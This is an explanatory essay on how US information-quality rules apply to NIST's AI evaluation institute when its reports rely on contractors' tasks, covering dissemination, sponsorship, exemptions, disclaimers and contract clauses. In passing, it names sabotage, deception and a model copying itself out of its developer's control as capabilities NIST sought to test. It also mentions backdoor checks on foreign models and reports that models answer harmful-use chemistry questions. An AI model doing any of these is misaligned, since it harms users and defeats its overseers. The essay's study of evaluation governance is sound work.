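# Scientific quality standards for US government AI evaluation reports that use contracted work

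## The institute, its contractors and the rules on government information

The US government tests artificial intelligence (AI) models through a small institute inside the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the Department of Commerce's measurement laboratory. The institute publishes some of its results as reports on what a model can do and what dangers it poses. Outside firms write part of the test material under contract. When a federal agency publishes findings like these, it must meet general rules on the quality of government information, which stem from the Information Quality Act (IQA), a provision Congress passed in 2000. The White House Office of Management and Budget (OMB) wrote the government-wide version of these rules for data and analyses of every kind, so applying them to an AI evaluation that includes a contractor's work takes some interpretation.

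### Three names since 2023

The Biden administration created the body as the US AI Safety Institute, which was announced at the AI Safety Summit in the UK in November 2023, according to EA Crux Project's *US AI Safety Institute*. In June 2025 Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick renamed it the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI). Nextgov's *Commerce rebrands its AI Safety Institute* (2025) reports that the center stayed in NIST and was to focus more on the potential of commercial AI while still evaluating safety and vulnerabilities. The current name, the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI), dates from 2026. It echoes President Trump's renaming of AI as "super intelligence" in an executive order, reported in Dinner's *'We are getting a lot of pressure from the administrator himself'* (2026). Older publications keep the older names, so one bibliography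 may list the same body under three names.

The institute is small for its task. It receives $10 million a year, about an eighth of its British counterpart's budget, according to ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026), an Associated Press story from November. It had no permanent leader at that point, and the head of NIST was also its acting director. Two former officials told the Associated Press that the institute's officials had recently been asked to report informally to a White House office. A month earlier, Reuters' *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House* (2026) had relayed a report of plans to move three senior officials to the White House, under the president's science adviser and the national cyber director.

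These arrangements affect which quality rules apply, because each agency is responsible for its own publications under its own guidelines. NIST's guidelines cover the reports NIST issues. If a White House office issued the same findings, a critic would have to start from that office's obligations instead.

### What it tests and what it publishes

NIST has assigned the institute to lead unclassified evaluations of AI capabilities that may threaten national security, chiefly in cybersecurity, biosecurity and chemical weapons, according to the institute's home page, *Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI)*. The institute also compares American systems with those of adversaries and checks foreign models for backdoors, meaning hidden behavior that someone has planted. Other agencies take part through the TRAINS Taskforce, which had participants from more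 than 10 agencies in May 2026, by NIST's count.

The institute's public reports on particular models mostly cover Chinese ones. NIST lists an evaluation of several models from the company DeepSeek and an April 2026 evaluation of DeepSeek V4 Pro. An assessment of GLM-5.2, from the company Z.ai, followed that summer. V4 Pro and GLM-5.2 are open-weight models, which means that their developers have released the parameters and anyone can download and run the models. The institute therefore needs no agreement with the developers to test them, though it does need computers to run them on. American models appear in the public record mainly through joint tests that the institute, under its first name, ran with its UK counterpart.

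Most of the institute's work on American models stays unpublished. NIST's *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing*, from May 2026, announced agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI that let the institute test models before release. By then it had completed more than 40 evaluations under agreements of this type, some of them on models that were still unreleased. Developers often provide versions with the safeguards reduced or removed, so that testers can see capabilities the safeguards would otherwise hide. The agreements also allow testing in classified settings. The terms of such testing are themselves partly undisclosed. CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* reported in September 2026 that the administration had finalized a voluntary testing framework in August without releasing it. Little of this falls under the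 IQA, which covers only what an agency distributes to the public.

The institute has also been publishing fewer reports. In June, *Trump administration reportedly halts public AI capability reports amid national security push* (Hsiao, 2026) relayed press accounts that the administration had told the institute to stop publishing on the capabilities of leading models. Members of Congress began asking about the lack of reports in August. The institute has still released some work, although by November the Associated Press was writing that it had stopped publishing its research. Its assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2 came after the reported instruction, because the model was not released until June 16. On November 24 the institute asked for public comment on a draft, NIST's *Towards Best Practices for Evaluating SI-Driven Uplift* (2026). (Uplift is the help a model gives a person beyond what that person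 already knows.) NIST's quality guidelines would still cover the earlier reports after a halt, because the guidelines apply to whatever NIST has disseminated since October 2002.

### Benchmarks, agents and evaluation runs

A benchmark is a standardized test for AI, with a fixed set of questions or tasks and a fixed way of marking the answers. A recent example is DualChem, which the company Scale AI developed with the institute. According to FedScoop's *Scale publishes first AI benchmark through CAISSI partnership* (2026), it has 600 chemistry questions whose answers could be used for good or harm. Experts selected the questions, and reviewers with doctoral-level training checked them. Scale tested about 30 models, which typically got half the questions right. The best got about two-thirds.

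An agent is an AI model that uses tools, such as a web browser or a command line, and takes many steps by itself to finish a task for a user. A set of written questions is a poor test of an agent. To measure hacking ability, for instance, someone has to build a simulated computer system with a weakness, set a goal such as retrieving a hidden file, and write a program that checks whether the agent achieved the goal. Knowing how long the same task takes a human expert also helps, because a success rate is hard to interpret when the difficulty of the tasks is unknown.

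An evaluation run is one pass of one model through a test under fixed settings. The settings include the instructions the model receives, the tools it may use, how much text it may produce and how many attempts it gets. A model's output is partly random, so a second run under the same settings can give a different score. Careful evaluators therefore repeat the run and report the spread. The score also depends on who hosts the model, because a bad setup can make the model look weaker than it is.

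A published result depends on both the model's ability and many decisions by the people who wrote the tasks, designed the scoring and ran the software, any of whom may have been contractors.

### What the institute buys

In September 2025 NIST gave the firm Analygence the largest single order on record, a one-year order worth up to $2,095,338. It is for developing tasks to assess the cybersecurity capabilities of frontier models, the most advanced available. According to HigherGov (2025), a database of federal contracts, NIST reserved the competition for small businesses, received two bids and placed the order under an existing contract for cybersecurity and privacy support. NIST pays by the labor hour, so it is buying experts' time as much as a finished product. About a quarter of the way through the one-year term, it had committed $813,700.

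For chemistry and biology, NIST chose a looser arrangement. On August 14, 2025, it signed basic ordering agreements with five organizations. NIST's *Develop Evaluations and Benchmarks for Assessing Chemical and Biological Capabilities* (2025) lists them as Battelle Memorial Institute, Deloitte Consulting, Frontier Design Group, SecureBio and Signature Science. The agreements have a total ceiling of $3 million and last one year, with options for NIST to extend them to five. They set the terms in advance, and NIST buys work only when it places an order. Federal Compass' *AI Assessing Chemical and Biological Capabilities BOA* records a $331,800 order to SecureBio in October 2025.

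The parties describe this work differently. In NIST's solicitation, *Develop Evaluations and Benchmarks for Assessing Chemical and Biological Capabilities*, the contractor provides or develops "resources" and the institute conducts the testing. Signature Science (2025) announced that it would apply its expertise "to evaluate AI models for risk of malicious misuse". Companies naturally describe their own role generously in announcements, but a reader who saw only this one could mistake the institute's eventual finding for the contractor's.

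NIST also published two "sources sought" notices, in which an agency asks who could do a job before deciding whether to hold a competition. They show what NIST wanted to buy but are not evidence that it bought anything. In the March 2025 notice, NIST (2025) looked for firms to help test how well models do software engineering and AI research. It wanted benchmarks with automatic scoring, tasks with data on how long human experts take to do them, evaluation methods, and software for generating more tasks. The listed capabilities ranged from fixing bugs and managing the training of large models to sabotage, deception and a model's copying itself out of its developer's control.

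The other notice, NIST's *AI Model Hosting and Inference* (2026), concerned the computing needed to run open-weight models. NIST wanted a host that could offer a new model within a few business days of its release, keep no record of the institute's queries, and operate entirely within the United States. It also asked for a checklist proving that the host was serving each model correctly, including its reasoning and tool use. This is a sensible precaution because a faulty setup can greatly lower a model's score. NIST expected to award a contract by the end of June 2026, but it stated that the notice did not commit it to anything.

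The two databases together show about $1.15 million in commitments under the Analygence order and SecureBio's agreement. That is modest in absolute terms but a fairly large share of a $10 million annual budget, and it pays for the part of the work that most affects whether a finding is valid.

### Research agreements are a different thing

Under a collaborative research and development agreement (CRADA), a federal laboratory and an outside partner do research together. The laboratory may contribute staff, equipment and facilities, but federal law does not let it pay the partner. DualChem came out of a CRADA that Scale and the institute announced in February 2025. Max Fenkell, a Scale executive, told FedScoop that the government had picked chemistry as the subject. Scale then built the test, ran the models and announced the results. Fenkell said that the analysis and the policy decisions belonged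 to the government.

The institute signed another CRADA in March 2026, this one with OpenMined, a nonprofit that makes software for computing on data its owner does not want to reveal. NIST's *CAISI signs CRADA with OpenMined to Enable Secure AI Evaluations* (2026) explains that the partners want to make rigorous evaluation possible where the data, the model or the benchmark has to stay confidential. This secrecy has a scientific purpose as well as a commercial one. Fenkell pointed out that models "overfit" to widely available tests, in effect learning the exam, so the questions in a good benchmark have to stay out of circulation, although keeping them secret also makes it harder for outsiders to check a result.

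The agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI are different again because these companies supply the models being tested. For the quality rules, what an arrangement is called matters less than who decides what to release and who approves the text, so payment alone does not make a contractor's paper a government finding.

### The chain of rules

The IQA is Section 515 of a spending bill of more than 700 pages, and it takes up less than a page. In *The Information Quality Act*, a study for the Congressional Research Service, Copeland (2006) found that Congress held no hearings or debates specifically on the Act and that no committee filed a report on it. Representative Jo Ann Emerson is generally considered its main sponsor, though some press accounts credit Jim Tozzi, a former OMB official. In April 2000, OMB wrote to Emerson that it was not convinced new uniform rules would add much,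 and that they might even use up resources better spent on quality. The Act, passed eight months later, required OMB to issue them.

Business groups welcomed the act as a way to make agencies base regulations on the best available science. Environmental and consumer groups expected companies to use it to delay health and safety rules. Both sides were thinking of regulators. NIST says it does not expect to issue "influential" scientific information, which must meet the strictest standards, because it is not a regulator.

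In the act, Congress told OMB to issue guidelines but did not define quality. Most of the working definitions come from OMB's final guidelines of February 2002, which define quality as utility (usefulness to the intended readers), objectivity (accuracy and lack of bias, in substance and presentation) and integrity (protection against tampering). OMB also required every agency to write its own guidelines, let affected people seek corrections, and report on the complaints it received.

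OMB has added to these rules twice. In December 2004, its Peer Review Bulletin (M-05-03) required agencies to have influential scientific information peer reviewed before release. NOAA, the weather and oceans agency, which is in the Commerce Department like NIST, says the bulletin sets minimum standards for review, with public disclosure of the process and a chance for public input. In April 2019, OMB issued a memorandum (M-19-15) that tightened how agencies identify influential information and respond to requests for correction.

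The Department of Commerce's *Guidelines for Ensuring and Maximizing the Quality, Objectivity, Utility, and Integrity*, from October 2002, mainly leaves each of the department's agencies to set its own standards and run its own correction procedure, because the agencies do work as different as counting the population and forecasting the weather. Each agency must answer a correction request within 60 days or explain the delay.

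The NIST Guidelines, last updated on July 8, 2026, come at the end of the chain and are the first thing to read for a question about one of the institute's reports. They set out what NIST counts as dissemination, what it exempts, how it reviews material before release, and how to ask for a correction. NIST commits to meeting the OMB and Commerce guidelines as well as its own. Its definition of scientific information includes data, models, analyses and technical information from engineering and the sciences, which clearly covers AI evaluations. However, the exemptions are wider than a newcomer might expect, and some of them cover technical publications by NIST's own employees and contractors.

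### The questions in order

Anyone about to publish or challenge one of these evaluations does best to work through the rules in order, since an early answer can settle later questions.

1. Is the finding the agency's own? If NIST has not disseminated it within the meaning of the guidelines, the IQA does not apply.
2. How should the report credit the contractor, and does its wording endorse the contractor's work or keep a distance from it?
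3. Is the finding influential? The answer decides how much NIST must disclose about data and methods, and whether the Peer Review Bulletin applies.
4. Does the finding meet the standard of objectivity, and could a qualified outsider reproduce it when the test questions are secret?
5. Who has to review it before release, and how independent must the reviewers be?
6. If it is wrong, who may ask NIST to correct it, and what must the request contain?
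7. If NIST refuses, will a court step in?
8. When should NIST revise or withdraw a finding of its own accord, for instance because a task turns out to be faulty?

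## Deciding whether a finding is the agency's own

The quality rules apply only to information that an agency disseminates, so anyone who wants to hold NIST to them must show that NIST put the finding before the public, not merely that it paid for the work behind it. OMB's 2002 guidelines define dissemination as distribution of information to the public that an agency initiates or sponsors, and NIST's own guidelines repeat the definition. A finding can thus become NIST's own if NIST releases it, releases an outsider's work in a way that suggests NIST agrees with it, or controls what the outsider releases.

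### The dissemination test

The simplest case is information that NIST prepares and publishes itself. OMB's example of this "agency-initiated" distribution is a risk assessment that an agency writes to inform possible regulation. NIST describes the category a little differently, as information it releases that reflects, represents or helps support its policies. This wording offers only a weak argument for excluding a table of benchmark scores on the ground that it supports no policy, because OMB's definition doesn't require a connection to policy and NIST states that its guidelines accord with OMB's.

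An agency also initiates distribution when it releases someone else's work in a way that reasonably suggests it agrees. This depends on the impression a reasonable reader would form, regardless of what NIST's scientists privately think of the work. If NIST posted a contractor's study on its website without comment, many readers would take it for a NIST finding. In 2002 the Department of Commerce promised that when one of its agencies passes on outside information without claiming it as its own, the agency will tell the public that the quality guidelines do not apply. If NIST gives no such notice, that is some evidence that it has adopted the work.

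A release by someone outside the agency is sponsored distribution if NIST directed that person to make it, or if NIST had the authority to review and approve the information beforehand.

### Why the power to approve matters most

OMB illustrated sponsorship with a procurement contract. An agency that contracts for research has sponsored the release of the results if it directs the contractor to disseminate them, or if the contractor must wait for the agency to review and approve them. The agency has not sponsored the release if it only supplies the money and the researcher decides whether to publish and what to write, even if the agency owns the resulting intellectual property.

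It is sensible to treat a finding as the agency's own if the agency approved it, but not merely because the agency funded it. The government pays for a great deal of research, and a test based on funding would make it answerable for conclusions it had never seen. But if approval did not count, an agency could avoid the rules by having a contractor publish text that the agency had edited.

OMB and NIST both define sponsorship by whether the agency has the authority to approve a paper, so an agency probably counts as a sponsor even if it never uses that authority. NIST could not easily avoid sponsorship by approving a paper without reading it. OMB's contract example is less clear on this point, since the agency in it does review and approve the results. A contracting officer who wants a contractor's paper to stay independent does better to omit the approval clause than to include it and not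 use it.

Other agencies use slightly different tests. NASA's *Guidelines for Ensuring the Quality of Information* apply to contractors whose contracts specify that NASA will "review and/or approve" what they disseminate. Under that wording, a right to read drafts may be enough. NIST's definition requires authority both to review and to approve, so a clause that gave NIST 30 days to comment but no veto would not meet it.

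Some critics of government contractors have wanted a much broader test. CircleID's *ICANN and the Data Quality Act*, by writers for the website ICANNfocus, argued that the act covered whatever ICANN, the nonprofit that coordinates internet domain names, disseminated under its agreements with the Commerce Department. Under OMB's wording, a contract is not enough, and a critic would also have to show that the department directed those releases or had the power to approve them.

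### What NIST excludes

NIST's guidelines list many kinds of material they do not cover. The entries below are the ones most likely to matter for AI evaluations. The examples are hypothetical, and the limits come from NIST's wording or from the OMB and Commerce guidelines.

| Excluded material | Example | Where the exclusion stops |
|---|---|---|
| Fundamental research communications | A journal article by institute staff on measuring uplift | When NIST presents the result as its official position or uses it to support one |
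| Publications, findings, data and research code that employees, contractors or grantees distribute | A contractor's conference paper about its biology tasks | When NIST directs, approves or adopts the release |
| Press releases and fact sheets that announce information released elsewhere | A notice that a new model evaluation is out | At the background information behind the release |
| Hyperlinks to other people's information | A link to a company's benchmark paper | When NIST distributes the paper itself |
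| Opinions | A staff member's forecast in a talk | When the presentation does not make clear that NIST holds no such official view |
| Material for government employees, other agencies, contractors or grantees | Test results circulated among the agencies in the TRAINS Taskforce | When NIST releases the material to the public |
| Correspondence, and reports for a single customer | A letter to a developer about its unreleased model | When NIST releases the material to the public |

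The entry on publications by employees and contractors is the widest, and taken alone it would exclude nearly everything, because employees write NIST's reports. OMB's narrower version exempts research that federal scientists, grantees and contractors publish in the same way as their academic colleagues, but not when the agency represents the information as an official position or uses it to support one. Commerce stated in 2002 that its agencies had created no exemptions beyond OMB's. NIST has since revised its guidelines, so that statement does not settle what the current wording means, but it is a good reason to interpret the entry as having the same limits as OMB's.

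### A report built on contractors' tasks

If the institute tests a model on hacking tasks that Analygence wrote, and NIST publishes the score, the finding is clearly NIST's. The exclusion for contractors' publications does not apply, because Analygence has published nothing.

NIST is also responsible for the tasks. Its guidelines require outside information used in a NIST product to be of known quality and consistent with the guidelines, and NIST must disclose any limitations, assumptions, collection methods or uncertainties. During the 2002 consultation, some commenters wanted Commerce to write the quality rules into its contracts. Commerce replied that its contracts already required work of appropriately high quality, but promised to consider any necessary changes. A contractor may therefore have no explicit duty under the quality rules even though NIST has one for the same material.

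NIST's most plausible way out would be to call the report a fundamental research communication.

### Could an evaluation count as fundamental research?

NIST's guidelines use the term "fundamental research communication" without defining it. *Public Communications* (2008), a Department of Commerce order on how the department's employees communicate with the public, defines it as a communication in which employees, as part of their official work, present what they have learned from basic or applied research in science or engineering. The results must be of a kind that scientists normally publish for their colleagues. The communication must not contain anything proprietary, classified or restricted by federal statute, or include matters of policy, budget or management. The order does not address the requirements of the IQA, so its definition is only a guide to what NIST means.

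NIST could reasonably argue that its AI evaluation reports are fundamental research communications. Testing AI models is applied research, and researchers often publish benchmark results. NIST counts manuscripts for its own Technical Publication Series as fundamental research communications, along with software documentation and other research communication in any medium. A paper in that series by staff scientists, mainly about method, would easily fit the category.

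CAISI's evaluations of particular models fit OMB's exemption for research papers less well. OMB exempted those papers because scientists publish them as academics would. *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026), a recent joint evaluation of a model from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, looks much more like an official position than a journal article does. It names no individual authors and opens with a list of the two institutes' findings. It is a web page on NIST's site, and NIST's guidelines list websites among the formats of scientific information they cover.

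The order's other conditions are harder to apply. The assessment compares the most capable American and Chinese models over time, which interests policymakers, but their interest does not make the scores a matter of policy. Although some of the benchmarks were private, a report can give a model's score on a private benchmark without revealing anything proprietary.

How officials decide whether to publish a report is also evidence of whether it is fundamental research. The Commerce order bars the department's agencies from approving or refusing a fundamental research communication because of its policy implications. Yet the administration reportedly told the institute in June 2026 to stop publishing its capability reports, amid a push on national security. If officials can withhold such reports for policy reasons, NIST will struggle to argue that they are fundamental research. But the order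 governs the department, not the White House, so the instruction does not prove how NIST itself classifies the reports.

The quality guidelines are best read as covering the institute's evaluations of particular models and exempting its staff's papers on method, but this is arguable because NIST does not list AI evaluations as either covered or exempt. The classification mainly affects whether outsiders can file a formal request for correction. NIST expects its fundamental research to meet information quality standards anyway, and the Department of Commerce's order *Scientific Integrity* (2026), which took effect in August, requires the department to correct scientific information that is wrong through honest error. The order applies to contractors as well as employees.

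### Papers that contractors publish

If SecureBio wrote a paper about biology tasks that NIST had paid for, and decided for itself whether to publish and what to conclude, the finding would be SecureBio's, even if the government owned the tasks.

DualChem, the chemistry benchmark that Scale built under a research agreement with the institute, looks similar. *Introducing DualChem* (Sehwag, 2026) attributes the findings to Scale, while noting that the institute and other government experts informed the benchmark's scope and its classification of questions. FedScoop reported one of those findings, that models usually answer a question even when they recognize that the answer could be used for harm. The government's input on the benchmark did not give it control over that conclusion. The answer would be different if the agreement let NIST approve the paper before release. It would also be different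 if NIST later repeated the result in its own report, because OMB applies the guidelines to an agency's later dissemination of outside research.

A paper that NIST had to approve is a sponsored release under both OMB's definition and NIST's, but NIST's exclusion for reports by contractors contains no exception for approved ones. Read literally, the exclusion would leave the definition of sponsored distribution with very little to cover. The definition should prevail, since it comes from OMB and NIST adopted it almost word for word. An approved paper is therefore fairly clearly sponsored, although a contractor or NIST could contest this.

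Whether a finding is NIST's own is less clear when its power of approval has a narrow purpose. A contract for chemical or biological work might let NIST block dangerous technical details but give it no say over the conclusions. That veto fits the words "review and approve", but the contractor would still determine nearly all of the content and presentation, which OMB treats as a sign that the agency is not the sponsor. NIST would have a much stronger case that it is not the sponsor if the contract stated the limits of its review.

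### Results that only the developer sees

The rules clearly do not apply when the institute tests an unreleased model and gives the result only to the company that built it. NIST excludes correspondence with individuals or organizations, and gives calibration reports and reports for a single customer as examples. A private report on a developer's model closely resembles a calibration report, in which NIST tells a customer how accurate the customer's instrument is. Sharing the result with other federal agencies does not make it public.

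NIST states that its commitment to quality extends to work for individual customers, but this promise about its own conduct gives outsiders no way to seek a correction.

Ownership is harder to decide when a developer publishes the result itself, perhaps in the documentation for a new model. The publication is the company's unless NIST directed it or had authority to approve it. Many testing agreements would include some control over how a company may describe a government test, and such a clause could make the company's statement a sponsored release. Because the administration has kept parts of the testing terms private, outsiders may be unable to tell whether a given statement is sponsored.

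### Joint reports with the UK institute

The test also applies to joint reports, such as the Kimi K3 assessment. UK AISI and CAISI had the model attempt a 32-step attack on a simulated corporate network. It reached step 17 on average, while the most capable American models averaged 28.5. The assessment attributes the tests to both institutes jointly, and NIST published it on its website in July 2026.

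That is enough to make the NIST version a NIST dissemination, subject to the argument about fundamental research. A critic of the step-17 figure would not need to find out which institute ran the test. NIST is also responsible for how it uses third-party material, including ExploitBench, a public set of 41 tasks from Carnegie Mellon University on which the assessment partly relies.

NIST might still try to send some complaints to the UK government. In 2002 a commenter objected to a national climate assessment produced by a research program in which NOAA was one of many partners. Commerce accepted that NOAA's future contributions to such a product would have to meet NOAA's guidelines, but said that requests to correct the assessment itself should go to the agency that created it. That case differs substantially from the Kimi K3 report, because NIST's institute is one of the report's two creators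 and the other belongs to a foreign government that has no duties under the IQA.

It is less clear whether NIST would count as a sponsor of a separate copy on the UK institute's website. Joint authors normally approve each other's text, and on a literal reading that approval could count as sponsorship. The answer would matter little as long as both copies were the same.

### A cabinet secretary's statement

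When the institute publishes an evaluation, the secretary of commerce may issue a statement about it. Commerce's guidelines give the Office of the Secretary the same responsibilities as the department's agencies, so a complaint about the secretary's statement should go to that office, not to NIST. A statement by another department's secretary would fall under that department's guidelines.

Commerce exempts a press release that only repeats the report's findings, but the exemption doesn't extend to the report itself. A critic should therefore challenge the report.

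It is unclear whether the press release exemption applies if the secretary adds a factual claim that the report does not contain, for example that a foreign model has a backdoor when the institute found none. OMB exempts distribution limited to press releases and does not require the facts to appear elsewhere, which favors the secretary. NIST's definition of dissemination also excludes press releases unconditionally, but its list of exclusions mentions only those that announce information it has disseminated elsewhere. NASA explicitly exempts a press release only if it has already disseminated the facts behind it. The narrower wording makes more sense, since otherwise an agency could put its least reliable claims in press releases, but neither NIST's list nor NASA's text binds the secretary's office.

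Much of what a secretary says about a report is also likely to be opinion, such as the judgment that a foreign model is a poor choice for American companies. OMB excludes opinions only if the agency makes clear that they are someone's opinion rather than fact or the agency's view. A secretary speaking for the department would struggle to meet that condition.

### The report that NIST did not publish

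In each of these cases, someone received the finding, but Wired reported in August 2025 that NIST had also finished a report that it never released. The report covered an October 2024 exercise with the nonprofit Humane Intelligence in red-teaming, which means attacking a system on purpose to find its weaknesses.

If that account is right, the quality rules do not apply to the report. NIST will not consider a request to correct information that it has not disseminated, and the IQA gives nobody a right to demand publication. Obtaining the text would not help a critic much, because a release under the Freedom of Information Act, the law that gives the public access to government records, does not count as dissemination. A leak would not count either, because NIST would have neither initiated nor sponsored it. Participants could publish their own accounts of the exercise, but the findings in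 them would not be NIST's.

NIST would have to meet the standards if it released the report or used the results in another public document. Until then, it can leave the report unpublished, whether the findings are flawed or merely unwelcome, and the IQA does not require it to give a reason.

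## Crediting, endorsing or disclaiming contractor work

Once NIST releases a finding as its own, it is responsible for the whole finding, including any tasks it bought. It still has to decide what to tell readers about where the work came from. The quality rules leave most of that decision to the agency, which has four broad options.

| How NIST presents the work | What the reader learns | Who answers for an error |
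|---|---|---|
| Adopts the result and credits the contractor | That NIST stands behind the result, and who helped produce it | NIST |
| Publishes it as a contractor's report with a disclaimer | Who wrote it and under which contract, but not whether NIST agrees | The contractor, and probably NIST if it approved the report or relies on it |
| Cites it as outside work | Where to find the original | The original authors for their work, and NIST for relying on it |
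| Uses it without naming the source | Only that NIST reports the result | NIST alone |

The last option leaves NIST's formal responsibility clearer than a disclaimer does, because readers see nobody else to blame. But it looks evasive, and readers lose a way to check the work. Someone who knows which firm wrote a set of hacking tasks can look at the firm's other tests and ask whether it also sells services to the companies whose models it helps test.

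NIST's own guidelines are a reason to name contractors, since they commit NIST to identifying the sources of its scientific information "to the extent possible", subject to confidentiality, privacy and security. Security is a good reason to withhold dangerous biology questions but a weaker reason to withhold their supplier's name, because NIST has already published the list of organizations that hold its chemical and biological agreements. NIST could reply that the source of a score is whoever measured it, which is fair if a contractor only supplied labor but less so if the contractor designed the test.

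### NIST's contractor reports

NIST publishes outside work in a series called Grant/Contract Reports (GCR). According to NIST's description of its series, a report goes into the GCR when the technical project officer, the employee who oversees the technical side of the contract, decides it has enough merit to release. The title page in NIST's template has "Prepared for" above the agency's name and "By" above the authors' names. The disclaimer includes the contract number and a statement that the contents "do not necessarily reflect the views or policies" of NIST or the government.

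One such report is a satellite-radar study of Florida's eastern coastline. NIST lists two firms, TRE Altamira and Exponent, as authors alongside a NIST employee, and states at the start of the summary that it contracted TRE Altamira for the analysis. Nothing in the series description rules out publishing an AI contractor's study in the same way.

NIST's instructions to authors require every publication in its technical series to carry the Commerce Department's seal and the NIST logo, as marks of an "official agency publication". The instructions also call for contractor reports to carry a disclaimer that they do not represent NIST's official position. The seal and the disclaimer are compatible, since an agency can officially publish a view it does not hold, but the combination can confuse readers, and those in a hurry will notice the seal first.

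The label may also indicate a lighter review. For economic impact studies, NIST's Editorial Review Board examines the work of NIST staff, but a contractor's report is reviewed by the employees who oversee the contract.

Other agencies' notices differ in how much responsibility they accept. Reports on work sponsored by the Department of Energy usually carry a notice that the government assumes no legal responsibility for their "accuracy, completeness, or usefulness", a much broader disclaimer than NIST's remark about views. Many Environmental Protection Agency reports by contractors instead carry a notice that the agency reviewed the work and approved it for publication. Given OMB's definition of sponsorship, an agency that uses this wording comes close to conceding that the quality rules apply.

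### Naming a product without endorsing it

NIST has a separate notice for papers that mention commercial products. The approved text says that naming a product "does not imply recommendation or endorsement", or that the product is the best available. NTIA, the Commerce Department's telecommunications agency, used nearly the same words in a 2007 report.

This notice suits an experiment that happens to use a certain brand of thermometer, but it fits an AI evaluation poorly because evaluators name products in order to rank them. In an older publication policy, which is still online but no longer updated, NIST warned authors that they could not "disclaim away" a comparison of commercial products. It barred its scientists from making such comparisons outside specific contractual work.

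The current rule is similar. According to NIST's editorial review page, the agency does not evaluate commercial products unless the evaluation is part of a formal agreement. Yet the institute tests Chinese open-weight models without agreements with their developers, because President Trump's AI Action Plan directs it to publish evaluations of Chinese models. That instruction presumably overrides a general editorial policy. But NIST has kept a disclaimer designed for laboratories that avoid comparing products, even though part of the institute's job is now to compare them.

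### Rights in the contract

A contractor's freedom to publish depends mainly on the data clause in its contract. The Federal Acquisition Regulation (FAR), the government's general purchasing rules, has two relevant standard clauses. The government has been rewriting the FAR since 2025, so anyone with a dispute should read the clause in the signed contract.

The general clause, FAR 52.227-14, gives the government "unlimited rights" in data that the contractor first produces under the contract. Data here means any recorded information, including software, so the clause covers test questions and scoring programs. The contractor may also publish the data unless the law or the contract forbids it. A contractor that claims copyright must acknowledge the government's sponsorship and give the contract number.

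The "special works" clause, FAR 52.227-17, reverses the default. The contractor may not use or publish what it produces "without written permission of the Contracting Officer", unless the contract provides otherwise.

NIST has a good scientific reason to want the stricter clause for a private benchmark, because publishing the questions would spoil the test. However, the power to refuse permission resembles the authority to review and approve that OMB treats as sponsorship, so using the clause may make NIST answerable for any paper it lets the contractor publish. NIST could reduce that risk by giving advance permission to publish everything except the questions and answers.

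Neither clause obliges NIST to name the contractor in its own reports. A firm that wants public credit has to negotiate for it.

### What a disclaimer changes

In 2002 OMB suggested that funded researchers include a disclaimer in their publications that the "views are mine, and do not necessarily reflect the view" of the funding agency. The Commerce Department's grant terms, which NIST reproduces in its guidance on public access to research, contain similar wording for publications from the funded work.

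A short disclaimer keeps readers who see a government contract number on a paper from assuming that the government agrees with its conclusions. It also protects the contractor. SecureBio, for instance, could publish an unwelcome result about biological risk without appearing to speak for the Commerce Department, and officials would have less reason to demand changes.

Critics can answer that the same notice lets an agency use a contractor's result without taking responsibility for it, because the word "necessarily" leaves open whether the agency agrees. Officials could publish an alarming result under a disclaimer, benefit from the attention, and refer complaints to the contractor, which has no duties under the IQA.

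OMB's guidelines address most of this objection. OMB offered the disclaimer "to avoid confusion", so it can help show that the agency was not endorsing a paper. But it cannot undo NIST's approval of the paper or excuse a later NIST report that repeats the result.

It is less clear whether NIST's guidelines cover GCR reports. The guidelines exclude documents that NIST did not write and does not intend to represent its views, but only "as long as the documents are not disseminated by NIST". A contractor's report on NIST's website would seem to fail that condition. NIST could respond that "disseminated" has a special meaning, under which distributing an outsider's work counts only if NIST appears to agree with it, and that the disclaimer denies such agreement. But NIST's project officer judged the report's technical merit before releasing it, which a critic could fairly call review and approval.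 NIST might answer that the officer judged whether the work was worth publishing, not whether it was right. NIST has never had to settle this question for an AI report, and the outcome would probably depend on how much its staff had shaped the text.

The critics have a stronger case about practice. If NIST published a contractor's finding under a disclaimer and officials then cited it in speeches as what "a NIST report" had found, the finding would circulate under NIST's name while the disclaimer stayed on the report's inside page. A critic could challenge those later uses only if they were themselves disseminations, and a speech might not be one.

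A notice protects readers best when it is specific. For an AI evaluation, NIST could state which firm wrote which tasks, under what contract, and how many tasks NIST staff checked. It could also state that NIST ran the tests and is responsible for the findings. This would take two or three sentences, without revealing any test questions.

### How CAISI credits its benchmarks

Under its earlier name, CAISI, the institute named the makers of public benchmarks and described the others as its own. CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026) describes 12 benchmarks used to test the model. It credits one to Carnegie Mellon researchers, one to New York University researchers and two to OpenAI. It calls the other eight "CAISI-developed" or "created by CAISI", and four of those are private.

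The report names no contractor or individual authors, and it has no acknowledgements, disclaimer or series number. A report in NIST AI 700, NIST's series for AI evaluation reports, would need a disclaimer page and citation instructions. Even then, a contractor might go unnamed, because NIST treats acknowledgements as optional.

The phrase "CAISI-developed" is broad. It covers three mathematics tests whose questions come from existing competitions, such as the Stanford Math Tournament, and a hacking test based on 285 challenges from an Arizona State University platform. CAISI names the sources of this material, so "developed" must mean something like selecting and adapting it. The phrase might also cover tasks that a contractor wrote to CAISI's specification, or tasks that employees wrote from scratch.

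CAISI was a little more definite about PortBench, its private test of rewriting programs in another programming language. Its evaluation of DeepSeek V4 Pro (CAISI, 2026) described PortBench as "internally-built". That suggests CAISI staff built it, although the description could also fit a contractor's employee working alongside them.

No public record links Analygence or SecureBio to a particular benchmark. NIST ordered cybersecurity tasks from Analygence and placed an order with SecureBio in the fall of 2025, and the GLM-5.2 report of the following summer includes private sets of cyber and biology requests. The matching subjects and dates are not evidence that either firm wrote those sets, and the work NIST bought may have gone into unpublished evaluations.

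The Analygence and SecureBio contracts came too late to have contributed much to the earlier DeepSeek results, which NIST announced on September 30, 2025. NIST placed the Analygence order that same month and the SecureBio order afterward. The announcement, *CAISI Evaluation of DeepSeek AI Models Finds Shortcomings and Risks*, describes private benchmarks that CAISI built "in partnership with academic institutions and other federal agencies". It does not name these partners, so readers cannot tell who helped.

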